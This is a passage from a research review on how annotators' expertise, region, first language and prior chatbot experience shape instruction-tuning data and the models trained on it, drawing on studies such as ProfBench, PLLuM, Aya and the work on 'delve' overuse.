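The experts beat every model on 10 of the 25 types. Their largest lead was on problem-solving activities, followed by translation, and they fell well behind on advice and recommendations. With so few answers per task, one or two good or bad writers could have produced some of these gaps. The models are also two years old, and current ones would probably score higher. Still, the results suggest that "expert" is too broad a category for deciding who should write training answers, since someone who translates well may not write recommendations worth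 imitating.

### Tasks for a junior colleague

ProfBench has fewer tasks than POLLUX, and each took far longer to write. A vendor recruited 38 annotators from 8 countries, who had to pass a test of subject knowledge and attention to detail. About 45% had a PhD and 18% an MBA, while the rest had other related degrees and work experience. They averaged 5.24 years of experience since their highest degree. They produced 80 tasks, 20 each in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, and spent 10 to 20 hours on each.

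Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA asked the annotators for tasks they might give to a junior colleague and that would result in a report of several pages. This explains much about the finance prompt, since a manager who delegates work supplies the background, divides the problem into questions and specifies the format. Professionals also have quick questions, such as the boiling point of a solvent, but the brief excluded them. The prompts are therefore good evidence of what professionals delegate, but weaker evidence of what they would ask a chatbot day to day.

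Each annotator could write at most five tasks, which is about 6% of the benchmark but a quarter of the physics tasks. Annotators could search the internet for documents but could not use a language model at any stage.

For each task, the annotator also wrote a rubric of roughly 15 to 60 criteria. One criterion for the vaccine memo requires the answer to mention that breaching the facility's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. A generalist would be unlikely to notice if a fluent memo left this out. Across the benchmark, about 63% of the criteria concern reasoning, 34% concern retrieving information, and only 3% concern style. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't apply this weighting, so a model trained on these professionals' full answers would learn their style along with their reasoning.

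### From test sets to training data

POLLUX and ProfBench are both evaluation sets, so they can't show what a model would learn from the experts' work. Their evidence about prompts applies best to training sets, because people invent tasks in much the same way for both purposes. Their evidence about time and cost also applies. The difficulty of their tasks is less representative, because a training set also needs plenty of easy requests. Half of the prompts for most POLLUX tasks had to be hard, and NVIDIA wanted ProfBench problems that would challenge the best models of July 2025.

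Neither benchmark provides much evidence about how experts write answers. POLLUX has only 140 human-written answers. In ProfBench, three language models wrote the answers and the experts judged them. Rubrics don't show how well experts write, because a person who can list what a good memo should contain may still write a dull or confusing one.

### Models trained on expert and non-expert work

To test whether annotators' expertise affects a trained model, a researcher can have experts and non-experts annotate the same material and then train one model on each version. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (Yang, Tar and colleagues, 2019) did this with classification labels. Its annotators read summaries of clinical trials and highlighted the words that described the treatment. The models were small neural networks of a kind that predates today's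 language models, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest, but its design is still useful.

Crowdworkers had already labelled nearly 5,000 summaries. Yang and colleagues paid five people with advanced medical training to relabel 1,000 chosen at random and 1,000 that a program had predicted would be difficult. About 250 summaries were in both groups. The relabelling cost $3,000. In the table below, precision is the share of the model's highlights that were correct, recall is the share of the correct words that the model highlighted, and F1 combines the two.

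| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random summaries, crowd labels | 78.6 | 49.2 | 60.5 |
| The same summaries, expert labels | 70.8 | 63.5 | 67.0 |
| 1,000 difficult summaries, crowd labels | 83.7 | 44.6 | 58.5 |
| The same summaries, expert labels | 68.5 | 65.1 | 66.7 |
| All summaries, crowd labels | 82.0 | 54.2 | 65.3 |
| All summaries, with expert labels on 1,000 random ones | 85.1 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
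| All summaries, with expert labels on the 1,000 difficult ones | 83.6 | 60.7 | 70.3 |

A model trained on 1,000 expert-labelled summaries outperformed one trained on five times as many crowd-labelled summaries. Its recall was higher, though its precision was lower. Crowdworkers seldom highlighted the wrong words, but they missed many of the right ones, and so did the model trained on their labels. Expert labels helped most on difficult summaries. Having experts relabel 1,000 difficult summaries raised F1 by 5.1 points over crowd labels alone, compared with 3.1 points for randomly chosen summaries.

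The test somewhat favoured the experts, because medical experts had also labelled the summaries used for scoring. A model trained on expert labels may have learned both the experts' medical knowledge and their habits about where a highlight should begin and end. Earlier research had found no clear advantage for experts. Yang and colleagues suggest this was because those experts were medical students and some of the tasks were easier.

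If the same pattern holds for instruction data, a layperson's answer about a drug might be accurate but leave out an interaction that a pharmacist would mention. To test this directly, researchers could have pharmacists and laypeople answer the same prompts, then train the same base model on each group's answers. Neither Meta's observation about vendors nor the twelve-dataset comparison in *How Far Can Camels Go?* isolates expertise this way. Profession is especially hard to isolate when writers choose their own prompts, because lawyers, for example, mostly write about law.

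### The case for generated expertise

Developers may not need human specialists, such as pharmacists, if a language model can imitate them. Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on instruction data in *PiKa*. They took descriptions of specialists in fields such as medicine, law and engineering from a public collection of personas, and had GPT-4o write one demanding prompt in each role. GPT-4o then wrote several answers to every prompt, and a reward model picked the best. In one prompt, GPT-4o asked for an analysis of how sanctions and oil prices affected the Russian economy in 2015, including inflation, food import bans and the risk of a run on the banks.

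The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on 30,000 of these examples and compared it with versions trained on other datasets. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a model judges pairs of answers, the PiKa version beat GPT-4 Turbo 32.8% of the time after an adjustment for length. The adjusted rate was 24.1% for a version trained on 300,000 examples from Magpie-Pro, another generated dataset, and 14.8% for one trained on 652,000 WildChat conversations. Meta's instruction-tuned version, which Yin and colleagues say was trained on more than 10 million examples, reached 28.4%. On a harder set of user questions, the PiKa version scored 33.5% and Meta's scored 24.5%.

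These results strongly support using difficult, specialized prompts, and show that a developer can get them cheaply. They are much weaker evidence against hiring experts, because no dataset in the comparison consisted of expert writing. WildChat and a similar collection, ShareGPT, which Yin and colleagues call human-authored, contain the public's conversations with ChatGPT, in which people wrote the prompts and the model wrote the answers.

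GPT-4o both wrote the training data and compared the answers, so the trained model may have gained from sounding like its judge. Wang and colleagues warn of this kind of bias in *ProfBench*. They point out that Gemini 2.5 Pro received more than 97% of the available marks on a benchmark for which it had written both the scoring criteria and the reference answers.

PiKa's advantage disappears on tests with fixed answers, which don't depend on a judge's taste. The model trained on PiKa averaged 63.5 over six such tests, while those trained on the other datasets averaged between 63.2 and 67.1. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, the PiKa model scored 62.9, the lowest of the ten models compared. Thirty thousand examples in the roles of specialists evidently didn't make the model more knowledgeable about specialist subjects. Yin and colleagues attribute its weakness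 in mathematics to the small number of mathematical prompts. PiKa may also be less varied than Magpie-Pro, since its prompts are more similar to their nearest neighbours, with an average distance of 0.497 compared with 0.598.

Resolving the disagreement depends on whether experts have knowledge that the generating model lacks. A persona can lead a model to choose a harder topic and write more formally, but it can't supply missing facts. If GPT-4o has no information about the separate procedure for Russian sports disputes, telling it to act as a Russian lawyer won't help. In well-documented fields, a strong model may already be able to produce most of what an expert would write. Experts probably add more where practice is local, recent or rarely published.

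### The limits of experts

Even a developer who wants experts may not get enough of their time. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a team at a private American university for 12 weeks in 2025 as it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on their teaching. The team wanted the chatbot to learn from the university's teaching consultants, but recording real consultations would have required consent and might have damaged the trust between consultants and lecturers. The team staged some conversations instead, but it could recruit only four participants, and the transcripts were full of false starts and filler.

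Finally, the developers built a simulated lecturer, a chatbot that described a teaching problem and asked follow-up questions. Eighteen experts, paid by the hour, typed replies to it and produced more than 130 dialogues, about seven each. The team judged these too few for fine-tuning, so it generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues modelled on them. The team did not have time to evaluate the synthetic dialogues directly before training on them. The fine-tuned chatbot therefore learned from the experts mostly through a language model's imitation of their replies.

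The simulator also affected what the experts wrote about. Its questions were repetitive, and one consultant could manage only two or three conversations at a sitting and chose unusual problems to stay interested. If others did the same, the dialogues would under-represent the routine problems that lecturers bring most often. Some experts had reservations about contributing. One described giving the simulator "all my tips and tricks" even though it might take over the job. Experts also said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial company, which suggests that a private developer might attract different consultants or have to pay more.

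POLLUX ran into similar shortages. Experts in programming, STEM and general questions were available only briefly, so the team tested the 800 prompts in these areas on three models instead of seven. For technical problems, it had too few specialists for two to score each answer. Scoring the whole benchmark took 24,447 hours and cost about $262,000. When the team later trained models to score answers automatically, it used synthetic data, partly because a human-written set of the same size would have taken as much work again.

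A field with 20 tasks can also include only a few specialities. A physicist who works on lasers may know little more about cosmology than an interested amateur, so a dataset with a "physics expert" label may contain many answers that its experts wrote outside their own area.

How much experts disagree depends on the task. For part of ProfBench, two more annotators with the same expertise judged whether answers met the criteria. Their agreement was 0.912, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But while the annotators were writing the criteria, reviewers had marked 41.4% of them as needing improvement. Professionals apparently find it easier to agree on whether an answer meets a written standard than on what the standard should be. In POLLUX, agreement was high on safety and much lower on creativity. If two experts scored each answer for creativity, as the team planned, they gave the same score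 only about half the time. Writing an answer from scratch also leaves many choices open, so two experts' answers to the same prompt may differ considerably even when both are correct.

Knowing a subject is also different from explaining it to a stranger. The POLLUX panel for general questions wanted answers to avoid needless jargon and explain technical terms, and the crowd panel's criteria put similar weight on clarity. The experts' low scores for advice and recommendations may reflect a weakness in writing for ordinary users, but POLLUX didn't test this. On criteria specific to a field, the comments experts wrote to justify the scores they gave averaged 14 words, compared with 112 for comments by the model DeepSeek-R1. Four of the authors checked a sample of the experts' comments and found that 93.4% gave enough evidence for the score. That is enough for a colleague who knows the rubric,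 but a member of the public might need more explanation.

Some expertise may not fit into a typed answer. The teaching consultants felt that short written replies left out the deeper reasoning behind their advice, and one suggested speaking to the simulator instead of typing. Szymanski and colleagues recommend having experts think aloud or demonstrate their work so that developers can record how they reach an answer. Without such recordings, a model learns what the consultants recommended but gets few examples of how they identified a lecturer's problem.

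## What region and first language change

Two equally skilled lawyers may write different answers because they live in different countries. Suppose writers in Leeds, Ohio and Warsaw all answer the prompt "My landlord won't return my deposit. Write him a letter." The writer in Leeds will probably refer to the government-approved schemes that protect tenants' deposits in England, while the one in Ohio will rely on state law. The first will write "flat" and the second "apartment". The writer in Warsaw, working in Polish, will follow rules for greetings and punctuation that differ from those of English.

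Region also affects the prompts. Someone who asks what to cook for Independence Day has a particular country in mind but doesn't name it. If most writers come from that country, the model may learn to answer as if every user does. People carry habits from their first language into a second one, so an English prompt by a Polish speaker may differ from one by an American even when both want the same thing.

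### Polish e-mails

The clearest case in instruction data is PLLuM, a family of Polish models that six research institutions built with money from Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki et al., 2025) traces the project to tests in which ChatGPT's Polish was uneven and its knowledge of Polish culture and history was shallow.

More than 50 annotators worked on the project under employment contracts. According to Pęzik and colleagues, all of them had degrees, mostly in linguistics or other humanities, while those who wrote technical examples had studied computer science. New annotators trained for four weeks, and the team met every week. Senior annotators, all with doctorates, reviewed every example. The team didn't calculate agreement scores, which suit labels better than e-mails or dialogues, where many different answers can be good.

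| Kind of instruction | Training examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human-authored | 38,106 | 49.1% |
| Converted from existing datasets | 33,789 | 43.6% |
| Synthetic | 5,679 | 7.3% |

Annotators adapted at least 6,479 of the human-authored examples from three English-language datasets, replacing people and places with Polish ones and avoiding literal translation. The project's guidelines also contained local assumptions. For example, the model was supposed to stay neutral when asked whether coffee is better than tea, and the suggested answer adds that both drinks are popular in Poland.

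Local facts can also enter a dataset without a local writer. For part of the synthetic data, non-Polish language models generated questions and answers from Polish government web pages on topics such as taxes and identity documents.

Conventions are harder to obtain this way, as the project found with e-mails. In formal Polish, the line after a greeting that ends in a comma starts with a lowercase letter, and no comma separates the closing phrase from the signature on the next line. English differs on both points, and early versions of the fine-tuned models switched between the two patterns. Pęzik and colleagues found that fewer than 100 good, manually written e-mails were enough to make the model follow the Polish rules.

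Those examples made up less than 0.13% of the training set. They could still have a large effect because, as with the maritime lawyer's answers on salvage claims, the set contained few others like them.

Pęzik and colleagues contrast these examples with a Polish e-mail in the style of GPT-4, in which a student asks a professor for an appointment. The request is clear, but the e-mail starts the line after the greeting with a capital letter and puts a comma before the signature. Its first sentence translates the English "I hope this message finds you in good health" word for word, which sounds unnatural in Polish. Using such e-mails as training answers would teach a model to follow English conventions when it writes in Polish.

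Pęzik and colleagues do not report a controlled test of the handwritten e-mails' effect. Such a test would require training the same model with and without them and counting the errors on new e-mail prompts. The team also gives no error rates, and other examples added between versions may have helped.

The result is also weak evidence about nationality as such. Poles use both capitalization patterns in real e-mails and often ignore the comma rule, so a Polish writer picked at random might have taught the model the English habit. PLLuM's annotators followed style-guide rules, which people with linguistics degrees are more likely to know and which the senior annotators could enforce. Region and expertise therefore both contributed, and the project can't separate their effects.

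Some of the English habits came back during preference training. Annotators compared answers from various open models, including PLLuM's own, and wrote an answer themselves when none met the criteria. The trained models then occasionally made English-style errors in grammar, vocabulary and style, including the e-mail punctuation that fine-tuning had corrected. Pęzik and colleagues attribute this to preferences for answers by models trained mostly on English. Although the annotators spoke Polish, the answers they chose from were often not in idiomatic Polish.

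The models' knowledge of Poland depended much more on earlier training than on the instruction data. The team tested its models on 600 questions about Polish history, culture, geography and language. The table's second column gives the score of the original developer's instruction-tuned model. The third gives the score of the same base model after fine-tuning on PLLuM's instructions. The fourth gives its score after further pretraining on about 150 billion tokens, mostly of Polish text, followed by the same fine-tuning.

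| Base model | Developer's own version | PLLuM instructions only | Polish pretraining, then PLLuM instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 23.0 | 22.3 | 56.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 35.3 | 32.2 | 67.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.7 | 24.7 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.8 | 38.7 | 65.2 |

With PLLuM's instructions alone, three of the four models scored lower than the developer's version. These roughly 77,000 instructions evidently didn't teach the models much Polish history, although a few dozen e-mails may teach a model where to put a comma.

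### Volunteers in 65 languages

The Aya project, led by the research lab Cohere For AI, instead looked for local writers by inviting anyone fluent in a language to contribute. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,997 registered users and 204,114 prompt-answer pairs in 65 languages, with only about 2% of the pairs in English. It gives the number of countries as 119, while *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) gives it as 110.

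Contributions were very uneven across regions. Singh and colleagues grouped the languages by where they originate or are widely spoken. Asian languages received 58.8% of the contributions, African languages 27.4%, and European, Latin American and all other languages 13.8%. The African share is high for a project whose original list had 42 European languages and only 14 African ones. Singh and colleagues don't know why some networks of volunteers stayed active for the whole project, but they suggest that people may have differed in how much time they could spare, how they felt about sharing data, or how badly they thought existing technology served their language.

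Registered users were also unevenly spread across countries, with 346 in India and only one each in Afghanistan, Bulgaria, Kuwait and Tajikistan. In 12 languages, the five most active annotators wrote everything, so nobody can tell from the dataset whether a turn of phrase is typical of the language's speakers or only of those annotators. More than two thirds of registered users were between 18 and 35, and 68.1% identified as male. Only 6.6% named a dialect they spoke, so the records give little information about regional varieties within a language.

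The website may also have influenced who took part and what they did. At first, people could sign in only through Discord, which is unavailable or little used in some countries, so the organisers later added Google accounts. Contributors could earn more points for rating and editing an existing pair (up to three) than for writing a new one (two), and an edited pair may keep the assumptions of the person or system that produced the original.

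Üstün and colleagues used Aya's instruction data to train a model, but the results don't show what the volunteers' backgrounds contributed. They combined 199,500 of the Aya pairs with about 203 million examples from other sources, mainly converted and translated datasets. Before any weighting, the volunteers' work made up about 0.1% of the mixture. The model did better than a comparison model fine-tuned on a converted dataset in the same 101 languages, but other parts of the mixture could account for that. Wolof wasn't on the original list of languages, but the organisers added it to the dataset because its speakers had contributed enough. Their work wasn't used to train the model, however, because the base model didn't cover Wolof.

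### The same answer, different prompts

People with different first languages may also phrase the same request differently. In *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) tested whether that affects the answers people get. They took 100 examples from each of ten existing datasets and recruited 124 annotators with at least a school-leaver's command of English. Annotators saw a task and the desired output, then wrote the missing part of the prompt. In a multiple-choice task, for example, they wrote text for which the right answer would be C. Because the target was fixed, differences in the results should come mainly from the wording.

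The final dataset has 12,519 annotations. Reusens and colleagues gave the prompts to five models and compared accuracy for native and non-native writers. They also compared "Western native" writers with everyone else. They used that term for people who had learned English from native speakers from countries such as Britain, the United States, Canada or Australia.

On tasks with an objectively correct answer, three of the five models did significantly better with native speakers' prompts, but the differences were tiny. GPT-4o was right 94% of the time for native speakers and 93% for non-native speakers, or 95% for Western native speakers and 93% for everyone else. Most annotators described their English as advanced, so the models might have done worse with prompts from people with weaker English.

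The difference reversed and was larger on the one subjective task, in which models inferred the rating that a food review was meant to convey. GPT-4o inferred the intended rating for 84% of non-native writers' reviews and 77% of native writers' reviews. Its wrong guesses were too high about half the time for non-native writers and about 70% of the time for Western native speakers. Reusens and colleagues suspect cultural differences in how people express an opinion.

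On tasks that required longer text, the models also scored better overall with non-native writers' prompts. The scoring method may partly explain this, because it measured how closely each answer matched the model's answer to the original prompt. In the paraphrasing task, non-native speakers tended to keep a sentence's structure and replace words with synonyms, while native speakers reworded it more freely. Staying close to the original probably raised the score without improving the prompt. On tasks based on stories and news articles, most of the models did better with native writers' prompts.

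Telling a model that a prompt's writer was not a native speaker could affect its accuracy more than the prompt's wording did. When Reusens and colleagues correctly told Claude 3 Sonnet that writers were non-native, its accuracy on the objective tasks fell from 87% to 63%, partly because it answered some of them in Spanish, French or Indonesian. Accuracy fell to the same level when they wrongly described native speakers as non-native.

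The experiment studied prompts typed to finished models that are now more than two years old. Nobody trained a model on the prompts, so their effect as instruction data is inferred. Fine-tuning does teach a model which answers go with which wording, even if it doesn't teach the model to write the prompts. For example, if a British reviewer writes "quite good" to mean three stars and an American writes it to mean four, a dataset with only American reviews would teach a model to overestimate the British reviewer's rating.

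### Did "delve" come from Africa?

The best-known claim about annotators' region concerns words that chatbots overuse. After ChatGPT's release, "delves" and "underscores" became far more common in scientific papers. Alex Hern suggested in the *Guardian* in April 2024 that such words might be more common in the English of workers who supply human feedback in places such as Nigeria. The idea has lasted, and *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) cites a LinkedIn post about Nigerian English's influence on ChatGPT.

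The claim holds only if the workers came mostly from places where people use these words more, they preferred answers containing the words, and training on those preferences made the model use them more often. The evidence concerns preference data, not written answers. The workers may also have come from elsewhere, since the largest groups in InstructGPT's small survey were Filipino and Bangladeshi.

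Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, began with 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They looked for words that had become much more frequent between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT-3.5 also used more than human authors did. They found 21, including "delves", which had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words.

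They then searched the International Corpus of English, which has samples from many countries, and found no variety in which the 21 words were especially common. This is only weak evidence against the Nigerian explanation, because most of the samples contain about a million words. In a larger collection, mostly of news, "delve" occurs about twice per million words. If Nigerians used it twice as often, a million-word sample would contain about four instances instead of two, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

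To see which stage of training the words came from, Juzek and Ward compared two versions of Llama 2. In the base version, surprise scores were slightly higher for ChatGPT's abstracts (1.633) than for abstracts by people (1.616). In the chat version, they were lower for ChatGPT's abstracts (0.886 against 1.051). Later training had evidently moved the model toward ChatGPT's style. But the chat version had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so the shift could have come from the example answers, the ratings, or both.

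Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between pairs of abstracts, one with several of the words and one without. After exclusions, they had 607 ratings. Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference was not statistically significant. The preference was clearest when "delve" appeared in the first sentence, perhaps because some participants already associated it with ChatGPT. The method was also limited because instructing ChatGPT to include particular words sometimes produced awkward text.

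In a follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base and instruction-tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue nearly 10,000 PubMed abstracts. The tuned version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, against 0.6 for the base version, and "underscore" 124.9 times, against 4.3. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and it used 813 of those more often than the human authors had.

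They then generated 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts and scored each version by how many of these words it contained, giving more weight to words with a larger increase. They discarded every version that contained any of the 21 notorious words, such as "delve", since participants might recognise them. From the rest they chose 30 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring version of similar length.

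This time Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, to resemble the workers AI companies often hire. Almost half failed the attention checks or other requirements. The rest gave 4,039 ratings and chose the high-scoring version 52.4% of the time. The researchers report that this preference is highly significant and argue that training could amplify such a small bias.

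The statistical evidence is weaker than that suggests. The main test treats every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. A second analysis accounts for this and also gives 52.4%, but its reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The result is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which could well be chance. The very small *p*-value reported for this analysis comes from comparing the result with zero instead of 50%. Participants also chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase.

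The two studies are fair evidence that training after the base model makes these words more common, and weaker evidence that human ratings are the cause. Juzek and Ward say that instruction tuning isn't known to have this effect, but neither study rules it out. If the contractors who wrote a chatbot's example answers often used "delve", supervised fine-tuning would have passed the habit on directly.

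Neither study establishes whether the raters' region affects which words they prefer. The 2025 experiment had no comparison group from Britain or the United States, so it can't show that Africans like these words more than other people do. Comparing its African participants with the Indian participants of 2024 is unreliable because the two groups read different texts, only the Indians saw "delve", and there were far fewer Indian ratings. Juzek and Ward leave open whether location, dialect, age or the task itself explains the preference. Age could matter because raters tend to be young and most of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Hurried raters may also take an impressive word as a sign of quality wherever they live.

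*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports that chat models overuse words for similar ideas, such as "emphasize", "importance" and "innovative", in many unrelated languages. The popularity of "delve" in Nigerian English wouldn't by itself explain this, although a model could learn a style from English feedback and carry it into other languages.

### Differences within countries

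Even a real difference between countries may be a poor guide to any one writer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studied preferences among 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday prompts and chose between answers that expressed different values. For example, one answer to someone struggling with a loss might offer the comfort of faith, and another might say that healing takes time.

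In all five countries, people's choices varied widely. Average scores were near the middle of two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with security to concern with self-expression, but every country had substantial numbers of people in each of the four combinations. Hiring ten writers in Brazil would therefore not give a developer "the Brazilian view" of grief. If the ten were friends who answered the same advertisement, they might all hold a minority view.

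The models varied much less than the people. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models, and their English answers fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side, a range that covered only 41% of participants' scores. This limits what raters from any country can contribute, because they usually choose among answers that models have generated. On average, only 15% of sets of four such answers included even one with traditional values. Zhang and colleagues raised this to 60% by asking a model to write four answers with diverse values at once, and they used the method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. A person who writes an answer for an instruction-tuning dataset isn't limited in this way and can choose whether to mention faith.

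## What prior experience with language models changes

When people write training examples by hand, those who have read thousands of chatbot answers may choose different words from those who have read none. For example, a retired bus driver who has never used a chatbot might ask for help with a wedding speech by typing, "Hello, my daughter is getting married on Saturday and I have to say something. I'm dreading it. Can you help? Thank you." A marketing manager who uses one every day might type, "Write a three-minute father-of-the-bride speech. Warm tone, no jokes about the groom, end with a toast."

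The manager's prompt specifies the length, tone and ending. The bus driver's prompt mentions a fear that a good answer might address, but it leaves the model to guess what he wants or ask. A dataset full of prompts like the manager's would give the model little practice with people like the bus driver. The two men might also write different answers if a developer paid them to write the ideal reply. The manager might open with "Certainly!" and finish with a list of tips, because the replies he has seen do so.

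### Five parts of LLM experience

Researchers usually measure experience with language models crudely. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) list common categories, such as months of use, daily use, and novice or expert, and object that these treat any two people with six months' use as alike, though they may have learned quite different habits. A developer would learn more by asking annotators about five things separately.

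| Part of LLM experience | Possible survey question |
|---|---|
| Frequency of use | On how many of the past 30 days did you use a chatbot, and for what kinds of task? |
| Skill at prompting | Write a prompt that would get a chatbot to turn these notes into a letter of complaint. (A reviewer grades the result.) |
| Earlier annotation work | In the past two years, how many hours have you spent writing, editing or rating training data, and on how many projects? |
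| Knowledge of how models are trained | When a developer fine-tunes a model on your answer, what does the model learn to do? (Multiple choice) |
| Attitude to AI | From 1 to 7, how far do you agree that AI systems usually make work more accurate? |

These kinds of experience needn't go together. A translator who uses a chatbot every day may know nothing about fine-tuning, and an engineer who trains models may seldom ask one for help. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 19 specialists in writing, linguistics and related fields how they used language models. Fourteen used them more than twice a week, four used them sporadically, and one never did. Those answers are weak evidence of how well any of the 19 could write a prompt.

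Earlier annotation work may affect how annotators write in a way that ordinary use of language models doesn't. Someone who moves between projects as often as the screenwriter Ruth Fowler did could carry one client's rules about tone or headings into another client's dataset. This is conjecture, and developers can check it only if they ask annotators about earlier projects.

### How experienced users write prompts

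Novices tend to write to a model as they would to a person, according to earlier research reviewed in *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering* (Bashardoust, Feng and colleagues, 2024). They say "hello" and "thank you", explain their thoughts and motives, and rely on instructions rather than examples. They also draw general conclusions from a single success or failure.

With practice, people learn to write more specific prompts. In interviews for *From Prompting to Partnering* (2025), ChatGPT users described rephrasing their prompts, adding constraints, splitting a request into smaller questions and giving the model a role. The survey *How to Ask the AI* (2026) recommends similar methods for getting more consistent answers. The ChatGPT users also felt better able to spot and correct mistakes in fields they knew, so an expert annotator may use a model most skillfully within her own profession.

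Prompt length would be a poor way to tell experienced writers from novices, because a better prompt isn't always longer. *Substance Beats Style* (2024), a study of students learning to program, describes efficient prompting as guessing what a model can infer without being told. An expert can leave those details out, whereas students tend to lengthen their prompts after each failure.

Chatbot logs allow comparisons on a much larger scale. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed 11,905 people who appeared to be new to Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. Those who used it on more days sent more messages per conversation and wrote longer sentences, which Hicke and Tomlinson treat as a sign of complexity. They also used Copilot for different tasks. Programming made up 5.1% of conversations among people active on 10 days or fewer, and 8.9% among those active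 on at least 26.

Practice explains little of the difference between light and heavy Copilot users, because the heavy users were already different in their first conversations. As individuals continued to use Copilot, the complexity of their messages rose by only 6% to 10%. The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large.

In its March *Economic Index* report, Anthropic (2026) is more open to the idea that people learn by doing. It used a week of conversations from February 2026 to compare people who had signed up for its chatbot Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. Claude judged the longer-standing users' conversations successful about 5 percentage points more often. The gap was about 3 points between people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 after further adjustments for factors such as the model and the user's country. Each additional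 year since signing up was also associated with prompts that took almost one more year of schooling to understand.

Anthropic acknowledges that early adopters may have been more technical from the start and that people who got poor results may have left. Hicke and Tomlinson's study can better separate learning from these effects because it followed the same people over time, though for no more than six months and on an older product. If they are right, a developer that recruits experienced users will also get more programmers and professional writers, whose prompts could differ from other people's because of their jobs.

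People form prompting habits quickly. Zhu and colleagues analysed 139,535 sessions by 7,955 users of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and separated what people asked for from how they phrased it. Users generally settled on a limited set of phrases within a handful of sessions, and wording they had tried early was 5 to 50 times more likely to recur. They began to experiment again when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. An annotator who writes 300 prompts on different subjects may therefore phrase them in the few ways that worked for her on an older chatbot.

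A short course in prompting may not change much. Bashardoust and colleagues gave 29 science journalists in Switzerland two hours of training. Before and after it, the journalists used ChatGPT-3.5 to turn the summary of a medical paper into a social media post of up to 280 characters. Afterwards they rated their own expertise higher but found the model less helpful. A specialist judged the posts' accuracy, and how it changed depended on the difficulty of the task. Ordinary readers' ratings improved in some respects but not others. All 29 took the course, so any changes may have come from doing the task a second time. Still, the journalists' confidence rose without a consistent improvement in their work, which is a good reason to test annotators' prompting rather than ask them to rate it.

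None of these people were writing prompts for a training set, where guidelines and reviewers might reduce the differences. If the differences persist, they would affect which situations the model is trained on, although the bus driver's "thank you" wouldn't teach it to thank people.

### Recognising a chatbot's style

A writer has to recognise a chatbot's style to avoid it on purpose. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested who can recognise it by hiring freelancers to read English non-fiction articles and decide whether a person or a model had written each one.

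The test began with five people and 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. One person had never used a language model, two had used one a few times, and one used them daily but not for writing. On average, these four flagged 56.7% of the generated articles and about 52% of the human ones as generated, which is hardly better than guessing. Yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The fifth, a freelance editor who worked on model-generated text every day, made only two mistakes.

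Russell and colleagues then looked for more people like the editor. They found ten freelancers who often used language models and had a background in editing or writing, and gave them five articles that most of the original group had misjudged. Five of the ten judged at least four articles correctly and went on to the full set of 60. Four of those scored at least 90% and joined the editor in an expert group.

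The five experts judged 300 articles, including the first 60, and their majority vote was wrong on one of them. Some of the later articles came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-pro, and in some rounds a model had paraphrased the text or followed instructions to make it sound human.

This result shows how well the best readers can do rather than how well frequent users do in general. Recruits had to perform well to join the group, and six of the ten experienced ones didn't qualify, although some of those who failed on the five difficult articles might have passed the full test. Most of the experts were also editors, writers or proofreaders, which may partly explain their success. How often they used a model evidently mattered less than what they used it for. Three of the five experts used one only weekly, while the daily user in the unreliable group worked in finance and operations.

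Experience can also become outdated. One expert identified at least 87% of the generated articles in each of the first three rounds, but only 17% of those by the newer o1-pro and none of those o1-pro wrote when instructed to sound human. This expert had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human author.

The experts in the experiment looked for particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", whereas the other readers suspected any unusual word. A writer who knows these words could keep chatbot phrases out of her answers, or imitate a chatbot more convincingly. But the experiment produced classification labels, so it doesn't establish that experienced users write differently.

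People find it harder to agree on whether such text is bad. Shaib and colleagues asked three professional copy-editors which news articles and short answers they considered "slop", meaning low-quality text that seems to come from a model. The three pairs of editors had agreement scores of −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A measure that adjusts for how rarely the editors used the label gave slightly higher scores, from 0.07 to 0.21. Writers told only to avoid sounding like AI might therefore each change different things.

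### Attitude to AI

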